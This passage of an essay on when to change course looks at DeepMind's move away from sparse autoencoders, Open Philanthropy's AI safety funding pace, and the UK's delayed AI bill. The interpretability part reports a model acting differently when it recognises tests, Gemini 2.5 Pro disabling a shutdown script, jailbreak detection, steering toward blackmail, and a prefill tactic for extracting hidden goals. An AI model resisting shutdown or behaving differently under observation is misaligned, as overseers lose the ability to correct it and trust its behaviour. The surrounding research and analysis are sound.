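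The Google DeepMind team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and its new designs improved that score. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team admitted that it was unclear how to interpret the score. Perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a reduction in error implied. Nanda gave the example of an autoencoder that preserves 90% of a model's performance. Someone who wants to detect deception can't tell whether 90% is enough, whether they need 99%, or whether the figure has much to do with deception at all.

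A reconstruction score can improve for years without helping anyone judge whether the method is useful. Suppose the team thinks there is an even chance that it is, and reconstruction improves in nine years out of ten either way. After another good year, the chance is still 50%. Comparing the method with a simpler one would be more informative. If a useful autoencoder wins 70% of such comparisons and a useless one wins 10%, a single loss lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, and a second independent loss lowers it to 10%. Without any such comparison, the team is like the one in the first section that spends a year on programme A and runs no test.

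Readability scores had a similar weakness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team described a hypothetical autoencoder in which most directions stand for specific pairs of words, while a few unreadable ones handle the rest of the reconstruction. Its average readability would be very high, even though the directions active at any time would often be unreadable. They recommended giving more weight to directions that are active more often.

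*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

### The comparison with simple probes

In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. That changed when the team began to ask what it could do with sparse autoencoders.

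Smith and colleagues chose the practical task of detecting, from a model's activations, whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the request contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. The usual simple method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to separate examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The team expected the probe to pick up accidental differences between its examples, and so to do worse on unfamiliar prompts than a detector that relied on a few directions in the activations that people could interpret.

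The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, using four jailbreaks. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

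| What the linear probe used | New prompts of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Activations rebuilt by the original autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Activations rebuilt after extra training on chats | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The autoencoder had evidently lost information that mattered little on familiar prompts but more on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used only a few of its directions also fell short. The best single direction could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 directions could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder's directions and the linear probe.

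The result was the opposite of the team's prediction, but the test had weaknesses. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left the autoencoder almost no room to do better. In an early version of the data, one of the autoencoder's directions also seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. By the end, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

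Harder tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) examined settings where concepts are hard to detect and readable directions ought to help. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. Other groups had found poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or to steer it, meaning to change its behavior by altering its activations.

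Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have made them change course. The whole collection of results persuaded them, because if sparse autoencoders were a big advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they clearly outperformed other methods.

Autoencoders did better when nobody knew what to look for. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, and a team with autoencoders won. The DeepMind researchers therefore kept the method for exploring unexplained behavior, but argued that the field was putting more effort into it than its usefulness justified.

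### Proxy tasks, two-week limits and simple methods

In the December 2025 post, the team went beyond dropping one method and gave up its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It adopted three working rules to avoid fooling itself again.

Under the first, researchers measure progress on a proxy task, an objective task on a current model that stands in for a goal they have for future models. A task qualifies only if success on it would make them more confident of reaching that goal. Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned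 behavior then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite the work that had gone into them.

The second rule limits exploration. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a period they fix in advance, and the team aims for two weeks. They then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find such a task, they move on or extend the work once with a new time limit.

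This resembles the triggers and outside reviewers that helped executives drop failing products, but researchers may choose the proxy task after they have their result, which gives them some of the freedom that lets R&D managers keep a failed project alive. The team reduced this risk by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. By that standard, showing that steering along a direction makes the model commit blackmail more often counts for more than showing that the direction seems to represent awareness of tests, which counts for little.

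The third rule is to try the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its math problems or allow the shutdown. The researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model complied every time. Palisade Research, which designed the original demonstration, later found that some other models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not cover every case.

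Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team warned that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now". One reader raised the harder problem that the best method for today's models may be the wrong one for later models. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is", but a more capable model might recognize the tactic. If so, the team could be right that the simple method works best today and still neglect the method it will need later.

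### "Is this really mech interp?"

The team asked itself this question and answered no. It described its new work as something broader and said it didn't particularly care whether it remained the "Mechanistic Interpretability Team".

It also argued that interpretability researchers would bring most of their skills with them, such as working with a model's activations, investigating why a model did something, and testing an explanation when nobody knows the right answer. In effect, this is a claim that switching costs are low. The argument also weakens identity attachment, because a researcher known for careful investigation has less to lose by dropping a tool than one known for the tool.

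Some researchers were attached to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The DeepMind team admitted to a bias toward "fancy" techniques, and Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Kantamneni's group repeatedly found a promising result, looked harder for a good simple baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. They published the negative result anyway. Kantamneni later co-authored a major Anthropic interpretability paper, which is slight evidence that someone can argue against a method without losing a place in the field.

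A less generous reading is that the team gave up its method to keep itself together. Its new scope covers any work involving a model's internals or an understanding of its behavior, which could include nearly any project it likes. The team looks for problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage, so it chooses work to suit its existing staff. That is reasonable when people can't retrain quickly, but it makes the change easier than closing the team would have been. The team denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and pointed out that people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach.

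### The case for patience

A few days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal that the team had dropped. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He argued that full understanding would help most where behavior alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming. He compared it to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what is happening inside the software, instead of guessing from a few printed messages. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may look very different from current models.

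Gao agreed that research needs feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. Researchers can propose an explanation for part of a model, replace that part with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which Gao thought left plenty of room to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group could now explain behavior of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the group did this in new models it had trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is less direct.

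One reader replied that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model, and that proving an answer correct means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The reader asked how settling for answers that are merely more reliable differs from the pragmatic approach. Another reader defended the ambition on different grounds, arguing that once developers use a signal to catch bad behavior, they give the model an incentive to hide it. Simple detectors may therefore not work for long, and deeper understanding might last longer. This reader would call a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

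In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chose its problems. He argued that always asking how their work will make AGI go well steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less sweeping work.

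David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the team with a history of Venetian glassmaking, and Chris Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* listed discoveries that later proved useful. For example, the discovery of small mechanisms called induction heads inside language models led to better versions of a rival type of model. Such examples show that research driven by curiosity can be useful, but they leave out the projects that did not turn out to be. Several of the discoveries on Potts's list also made AI more capable, which does not necessarily make it safer.

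*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes the more specific complaint that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, while their competitors don't. It argues that if both are judged only by results on a task, only research that beats simple methods will survive, even if it explains nothing.

A two-week limit could therefore end good research too early, depending on how soon good ideas show promise. If one idea in 20 is excellent, and six months' work would reveal nine out of ten of the excellent ones, a researcher who tries two ideas a year finds an average of 0.09 excellent ones. Someone who tries 26 ideas for two weeks each does better if more than about 7% of excellent ideas show promise that quickly. This calculation leaves out the time needed to develop an idea and assumes that the researcher has 26 ideas equally likely to be excellent.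 Someone with only two serious ideas should spend longer on each.

The DeepMind post describes a slower project, in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring what the "Assistant" character in a language model is, without a clear goal. The team eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character. The DeepMind authors accepted that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a proxy task. They thought Lindsey's team could work with looser limits because it had unusually good judgment and early access to new models. They also told readers to treat the two weeks as a time to check in, and to allow longer for slower kinds of research.

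### What continued investment produced

Anthropic had accepted from the start that the benefits might be distant. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), it said that it was laying foundations and that its longer-term path had "often been obscure". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of interpretability reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

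Anthropic's continued work has produced results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes and reasoned in several hidden steps. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented a new tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens estimates how each activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This reveals which concepts the model is ready to put into words.

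Gurnee and colleagues called the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compared it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought. Goltsev (2026) summarizes the main evidence in *The Model's Inner Stage*. The J-space carries reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When the researchers removed it, the model lost its flexible reasoning but could still produce fluent text.

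The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in late May and early June 2026, and that the report changed partly in response. Other readers were less impressed, and *J-Space* (2026) points out that researchers have claimed several times in recent years to have read a language model's mind.

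This is better evidence for patience with the general question than for patience with sparse autoencoders, because the lens is a different tool. Seeing a model's unwritten reasoning could matter a great deal for safety, since a developer who reads only the written reasoning would miss it. By the DeepMind team's standard, though, the lens would still have to beat a simple probe, or just asking the model, at some useful task. This evidence also doesn't show that DeepMind should have stayed with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic used simple methods too when they worked, as with Sonnet 4.5, so its work was never a pure test of the patient strategy.

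### The five checks on both sides

For the first months of 2024, the DeepMind team had no particular result to wait for, because the scores it was sure to get could not have changed its choice. Its later comparison of autoencoders with simple methods could. On the other side, Nanda described people who expect autoencoders to match probes in a year and far surpass them a year later. He called this "kind of an unfalsifiable position", though it might be true. Specifying a date and a task would make it falsifiable. Amodei's goal has a date, but "most problems" and "reliably" are loose enough that people would still have to decide in 2027 what counts as meeting it.

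Nobody published an estimate of how much would be lost by delay. The DeepMind team thinks AGI may be two to five years away and wants its work to be useful within about ten. Its reasoning depends less on a deadline than MIRI's, because the team would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Some defenders of ambitious work also think in terms of ten years, so the main disagreement is about whether failure on today's tasks predicts failure later. Researchers could help answer that by listing past techniques that at first did worse than simple ones and counting how many eventually did better.

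DeepMind can still return to sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoders are public, its staff still know how to use them, and it announced a successor collection, Gemma Scope 2, in the same month as the change of approach. The field could more easily lose the ability to pursue a full understanding of models, because much of the knowledge is held by the people who do the work, and they would disperse if every laboratory stopped. DeepMind could stop at little risk to the field partly because Anthropic and OpenAI continued. The DeepMind team described ambitious reverse-engineering as one of several bets that should continue.

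A newcomer who took over the DeepMind team at the start of 2024 might well have made the same bet on autoencoders, since the method was new and the early results were striking, but would probably have asked sooner what the method was for. One longtime critic, who in 2021 had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems, said that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to its leading figures. Earlier tests, however, might have underrated the method. The team's first autoencoders had not been trained on real chat responses, and they improved when the researchers corrected this.

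The DeepMind team had not set a condition in advance for moving away from sparse autoencoders, but it made a prediction, found that it was wrong and changed course within months. Its conditions for returning are less specific. It said it might return for an important and tractable research direction, or after "significant progress" on the method's core problems, but did not say how much progress would be enough or who would judge it.

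## Open Philanthropy's slow growth in technical AI safety funding

A foundation can move unspent money from one cause to another with almost no difficulty, or keep it until next year, whereas a research team that changes its agenda, as DeepMind's did, has to retrain people and drop tools. Unspent money is therefore the clearest example of an option held open. A grant is hard to undo because the recipient spends it on salaries and computers, while money that stays invested earns a return and can still be spent on anything.

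Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has faced this choice on a larger scale than any other AI safety funder. It advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. It recommends grants, and the couple have the final say. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015. In March 2025 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it had been too slow to expand its support for technical AI safety, meaning research on making AI systems safe, as opposed to policy work.

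### The case for patience

Donors who invest their money and give it later, an approach supporters call patient philanthropy, can end up with more to give. 80,000 Hours (2020), introducing an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, pointed out that $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $125,000 in a century and $17 million in two centuries. Later donors may also know more about what works and have better projects to choose from.

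*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who support the same cause but discount later benefits at different rates. In the simplest version, the less patient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one invests all its money and takes over later. The patient funder thinks the other already spends too much early on, so it would consider adding to that spending a waste. Trammell calculated that when impatient funders control nearly all the money, a legal minimum on yearly spending would be almost as bad for a small patient funder as losing its whole budget.

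*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the strategy depends on investments growing faster than the economy. Otherwise the donor gains only if good opportunities become cheaper over time, which seems to require the world to get worse.

AI safety funders also face a deadline. Money saved for research that is meant to precede transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) is no help once that AI has arrived.

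### A yearly chance that the money comes too late

Suppose a fund can spend $100 on AI safety today or invest it at 5% for ten years. Each year there is some chance that the money becomes useless for AI safety, because AGI arrives or someone else solves the problem. The table shows what the $100 is worth on average after ten years, compared with $100 spent today, and what share of its money the fund should spend each year.

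| Yearly chance that the money comes too late | Average value of $100 kept for ten years | Best share to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $147 | About 1% |
| 5% | $98 | About 5% |
| 10% | $57 | About 10% |
| 20% | $17 | About 20% |

The best shares come from a formula that Trammell gives for a funder acting alone, and which *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* traces to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928:

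share = (rγ − r + δ) / γ.

The return on investments is r, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The discount rate, δ, is how much less the funder values a benefit for each year of delay. A yearly chance that the money comes too late adds to δ, as the chance that a project vanishes did in McDonald and Siegel's model. In the table, δ consists only of this chance and γ is 1, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The return then cancels out, and the best share is δ. If γ were 2, the best share would be 3% in the top row and 12.5% in the bottom one.

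With these figures, waiting ten years is better only if the yearly chance of AGI is below about 4.8%. An even chance of AGI within ten years works out to roughly 7% a year, and an even chance within five years to about 13%. But if ten years of research let each dollar do twice as much good, the $57 would become $114, and waiting would be better even at 10% a year, though still much worse at 20%.

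### How fast the models tell funders to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money meant for AI risk, starting with $4 billion. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI development, and how much to invest. Each extra dollar spent in a given year does less good than the one before, so the funder can't make up for lost time by spending heavily at the end. The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much research and influence have accumulated by the time it arrives. As they accumulate, that chance rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

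The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, for different median dates for AGI.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. They found that a hard safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off, probably because a funder with more time can save until it has enough to spend at the level where extra money helps most. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39% with a problem of medium difficulty and AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% with a hard problem and AGI around 2050.

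The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One input, the wealth of donors in this community, was out of date within weeks, because $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. In their model, a funder with less money should spend a smaller share of it.

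Michael Dickens reached a lower figure in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely to come soon. One reason is that Dickens counted money left over after AGI as useful for other good causes, while Cook and Corlouer gave it no value. Dickens said his model was not correct but might still be right in the ways that matter.

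The results of both models show that a funder can't justify a low spending rate by investment growth alone. The funder also has to say when it expects AGI, how hard it thinks AI safety is and what it would do with leftover money. Neither model establishes how much Open Philanthropy should have spent in 2024.

### Fifty million dollars in 2024

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that spending had been too slow and that "we're now playing catchup".

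Berger gave two reasons for the slow growth. Open Philanthropy had found it hard to hire qualified senior people, and Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. The organization looked for an outside senior replacement with extensive technical experience but didn't find one. Peter Favaloro took over the grants late that year.

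The organization had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and Berger thought it had been too slow to revise that opinion as AI improved. Researchers had long predicted that advanced AI might try to preserve itself or exploit the limits of human oversight. More capable models let them begin testing such predictions and countermeasures, so a dollar of research could achieve more than it had a few years before.

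Berger also gave a smaller example, information security for AI, which includes preventing thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Open Philanthropy had recognized early that someone should work on this, but in recent years nobody on its staff had clearly been responsible for it, and the organization had been slow to hire anyone.

### Neither reason was a reason to wait

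Waiting has option value only if useful information is on its way. Open Philanthropy's hiring problem was a limit on capacity, and so a form of organizational inertia. It already had enough information about whom to hire, and keeping the money invested for another year would not have solved the problem. The disappointment was an outdated belief about what research could achieve. In the first section's example, a team that puts programme B's chance of success at 20% is right not to switch yet. If the chance rises to 70% and the team never checks, it will stay put for a reason that no longer holds.

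Limited capacity to vet grants was a real constraint. A foundation that can't judge proposals may fund bad research, or fail to notice when good research goes wrong. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders seemed short of people to vet grants, and that their model held the returns to spending constant over time. But a foundation has considerable control over its own capacity. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants in its catastrophic-risk areas, which include AI and pandemics, grew more than sevenfold while the program staff only doubled. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, had already concluded that it had hired too slowly there. A year later he gave the same explanation for the slow growth in technical AI safety funding. Senior searches take months, so this doesn't prove neglect, but the organization knew about the problem before it paid out most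 of the 2024 money.

Grant approval procedures also limited funding. The technical team changed them in 2025 and more than tripled its giving that year.

An outdated belief is harder to notice than an unfilled job, because nobody has to do anything to keep it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that at the start of each of the last few years he had thought AI progress would not necessarily slow down, but "on some level" had expected it to. He had spent most of his career there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. Tuna similarly said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, that she had been glad people were working on AI safety but had not fully felt their urgency.

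The organization could have tested the belief by asking researchers what they would do with more money. In early 2025 it published a call for technical proposals, expecting to spend at least $40 million over a few months. That year it gave $157 million to technical AI safety through more than 200 grants. Some of those projects would not have existed a year earlier. In 2024 Berger estimated that the number of fundable projects on catastrophic risks was growing by about 50% a year. If that rate held for technical AI safety, the organization could have found about $105 million of comparable projects in 2024, roughly twice what it funded. This figure is rough because the estimate also covered work on pandemics, and Berger saw signs that growth was slowing.

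The delay does badly on the first two of the five checks. Berger did not describe any result or date that the organization was waiting for, and the organization had not published an estimate of the loss from a slow year. Cook and Corlouer had put a free tool for making such estimates online in October 2022.

It is less clear whether waiting preserved the option to spend the money later. Good Ventures still had its money, but Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half during 2022 and then recovered about half the loss, largely because of swings in Meta's share price. Unspent money remained exposed to such losses.

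Delays in building the field's capacity were harder to make up. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. MATS grew from five fellows in its first group to about 100 per group by early 2026, with several groups a year, and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full time in AI safety and security. If Open Philanthropy had invested the $250,000 at 5% instead, it would have had about $335,000 after six years, but no amount of money in 2025 could have bought six years' worth of trained researchers. Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average early grant.

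The question about a newcomer can be tested unusually directly here, but the result is ambiguous. Favaloro took over the technical grants at the end of 2024, and Emily Oehlsen, who had led the global health work, took charge of all AI grantmaking in March 2025. Giving then tripled. In the acquisitions and banks described earlier, a successor's change of policy suggested that the predecessor had been reluctant to change course. Here the increase could also have come from Berger's decision to spend faster, which he announced in the month Oehlsen started, or from the rapid improvement in AI models. Cotra had also moved to work on the possibility that transformative AI was close, so she was not defending a rival programme.

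Open Philanthropy acted once Berger had reached his conclusion, which he had published when nobody outside the organization could have shown it was true. But the organization had set no trigger for acting, so the timing depended on when its leaders happened to change their minds.

### Whether it was reasonable at the time

Before 2023 there was a good case for restraint, since it was reasonable to doubt that more funding would make AI safer. Research on weak models can lose its value as the models change. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Some expensive bets had also gone badly. Open Philanthropy had been a major supporter of MIRI, whose leaders said in 2020 that their main research programme had failed. Berger did not say which technical grants had disappointed Open Philanthropy.

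The FTX Future Fund gave Open Philanthropy another reason to hold back. Bankman-Fried's fund was spending quickly on the same problems, and Open Philanthropy expected it to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. In Trammell's model, a patient funder should save while a less patient one spends. Abundant money also lowered Open Philanthropy's standards. It helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, and later asked the owner to sell it because the grant fell below its new, higher bar. Berger did not regret every such grant. He thought that if a funder's past grants all still look good after its expected money has halved, it was not spending aggressively enough.

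This defence became much weaker when FTX collapsed. Berger himself calculated that the collapse had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, making each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in early 2023 and aimed to double its spending on these risks within a few years. But that year it mostly added staff, and its grants hardly grew. By 2024 the public had been using ChatGPT for more than a year and Open Philanthropy's own staff expected more from AI, so the old view of technical research was overdue for review.

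Whether the total was too low depends on how soon one expects transformative AI. Without Bankman-Fried's share, the $4 billion in Cook and Corlouer's model falls to about $1.9 billion. At their lowest spending rate, 5% a year, funders as a group should have spent $95 million annually. At 30%, the rate for AGI around 2030, they should have spent about $570 million. Open Philanthropy's wider AI safety work, including security and training people for the field, came to $168 million in 2024, which is well above the first figure but less than a third of the second. The comparison is crude because the value of the remaining donors' shares recovered after 2022. Still, it suggests that Berger's verdict depends on his coming to expect transformative AI sooner, and that a funder with a longer timeline might reasonably have spent the same amount without regretting it.

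### Lead poisoning, where the foundation did wait for information

Open Philanthropy has also described a delay that it does blame on waiting for evidence. In 2019 it identified lead poisoning in poorer countries as a possible area to fund, and in 2021 it received a report it had commissioned. It then decided that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had the subject covered. After the person who led GiveWell's lead work moved to Open Philanthropy in July 2022, the staff spent another nine months on their own investigations, which continued to support the case for funding. In March 2023 they were about to look for someone to run the program, but waited for a review of the whole organization's budget. The work got its own budget six months later. In the two and a half years after the report, Open Philanthropy made three grants related to lead.

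Berger wrote that each decision seemed reasonable in isolation but that together they amounted to a "painfully long delay". Each pause would have passed part of the first check because it had a named source of information. But nobody asked whether the new information was likely to change the choice, and every investigation confirmed the previous one's findings. An organization that counts only its current wait can always find that it is short. Open Philanthropy would have had to count from 2019 to see how long this delay was.

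The lesson from lead applies only partly to AI. Open Philanthropy studied lead too much before acting, while in technical AI safety it left an old conclusion unexamined. More research might have fixed the problem in AI safety but would have further delayed action on lead. Putting someone in charge with a budget would have helped in both cases, and Berger recommended funding the most promising projects while investigations continue.

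### More than a billion dollars in 2026

Spending has risen sharply since Berger's admission. In September 2026 Oehlsen, by then president of Coefficient Giving, gave the figures for its wider AI safety work in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | Technical AI safety research | Technical research, security and field-building together |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
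| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | More than $1 billion (expected) |

The organization committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years.

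Oehlsen explained the hurry by saying that she now expects transformative AI sooner and that she expects a wave of new donors. She also argued that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Patient philanthropists assume the reverse. Her reasoning still partly fits Trammell's model, because a funder who expects others to give later has less reason to save.

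Capacity remains the main limit, according to Oehlsen, though it has proved more flexible than it looked in 2024. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. It planned to hire about 70 people across all its work in 2026, but it competes with AI companies that can pay safety staff millions of dollars a year. It also lost some of its longest-serving AI strategists in 2025, including Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. Berger wanted to rebuild a research team that could turn broad thinking about AI into funding plans.

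The organization is still underestimating its growth. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would spend time starting organizations that could absorb more money later. Six months after that warning, the organization expected AI giving to nearly triple. Berger could not have known how many large proposals would arrive, but if the organization keeps underestimating its growth, it will keep hiring too few people.

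Open Philanthropy's mistakes matter more because the field has no other funder of similar size. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest that relies partly on best guesses, estimated that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. Researchers had no comparable funder to apply to if Open Philanthropy held an outdated view, so a slow year in its grantmaking was close to a slow year for the whole field.

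Outsiders could now worry that the organization is moving too fast. Quicker approvals and larger grants leave less time to find problems, and Berger acknowledged that extrapolating from recent AI progress is the kind of reasoning that can drive bubbles. Oehlsen wrote that the organization would keep turning down many good proposals and would put impact before the amount of money moved, but she did not name a result that would make it slow down. Berger had said in 2024 that he expected to revisit the split between catastrophic risks and global health before the end of 2026, which would be a chance to reconsider the pace.

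## The United Kingdom's delayed frontier AI bill

Unlike Open Philanthropy, which left an old conclusion about AI safety unexamined, the British government founded an institute to study the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, and said it would legislate once it understood the risks better. Much of the evidence that followed was worrying. But at the end of November 2026, more than two years after a new government had promised binding rules for the largest developers, there was still no bill.

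### Promises and postponements

The government set out its first plan in a white paper in March 2023. It asked existing regulators, such as those for competition and data protection, to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. The principles had no legal force, though ministers expected to later give regulators a duty to consider them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) answered the public consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which shares its title with the white paper. Ministers kept the white paper's approach for most AI but admitted that it might not work for the most capable general-purpose models. One flaw in such a model could cause harm in many sectors at once, and no single regulator was responsible for it. Ministers concluded that every country would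 eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured".

DSIT said it would consider binding rules if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way, and if it doubted that all the companies would keep their voluntary commitments. It also had to conclude that existing legal powers were not enough and that new rules would not unduly hold back innovation and competition. It promised an update by the end of 2024.

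The Conservatives lost the general election that July to Labour, whose manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, included an intention to legislate, but the accompanying list of bills had none on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said legislation would come within the next year.

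Instead, the bill slipped repeatedly. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that it would not appear before the next King's Speech, expected in 2026. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a committee witness had heard rumours that even the consultation had slipped into the new year, and expected a very narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

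By January 2026 ministers would no longer give a date for the bill. When an MP asked for its timetable, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July a peer asked about AI legislation, and the minister's answer was about a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

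The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill the same month (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). A government spokesperson then told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

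### The evidence dilemma

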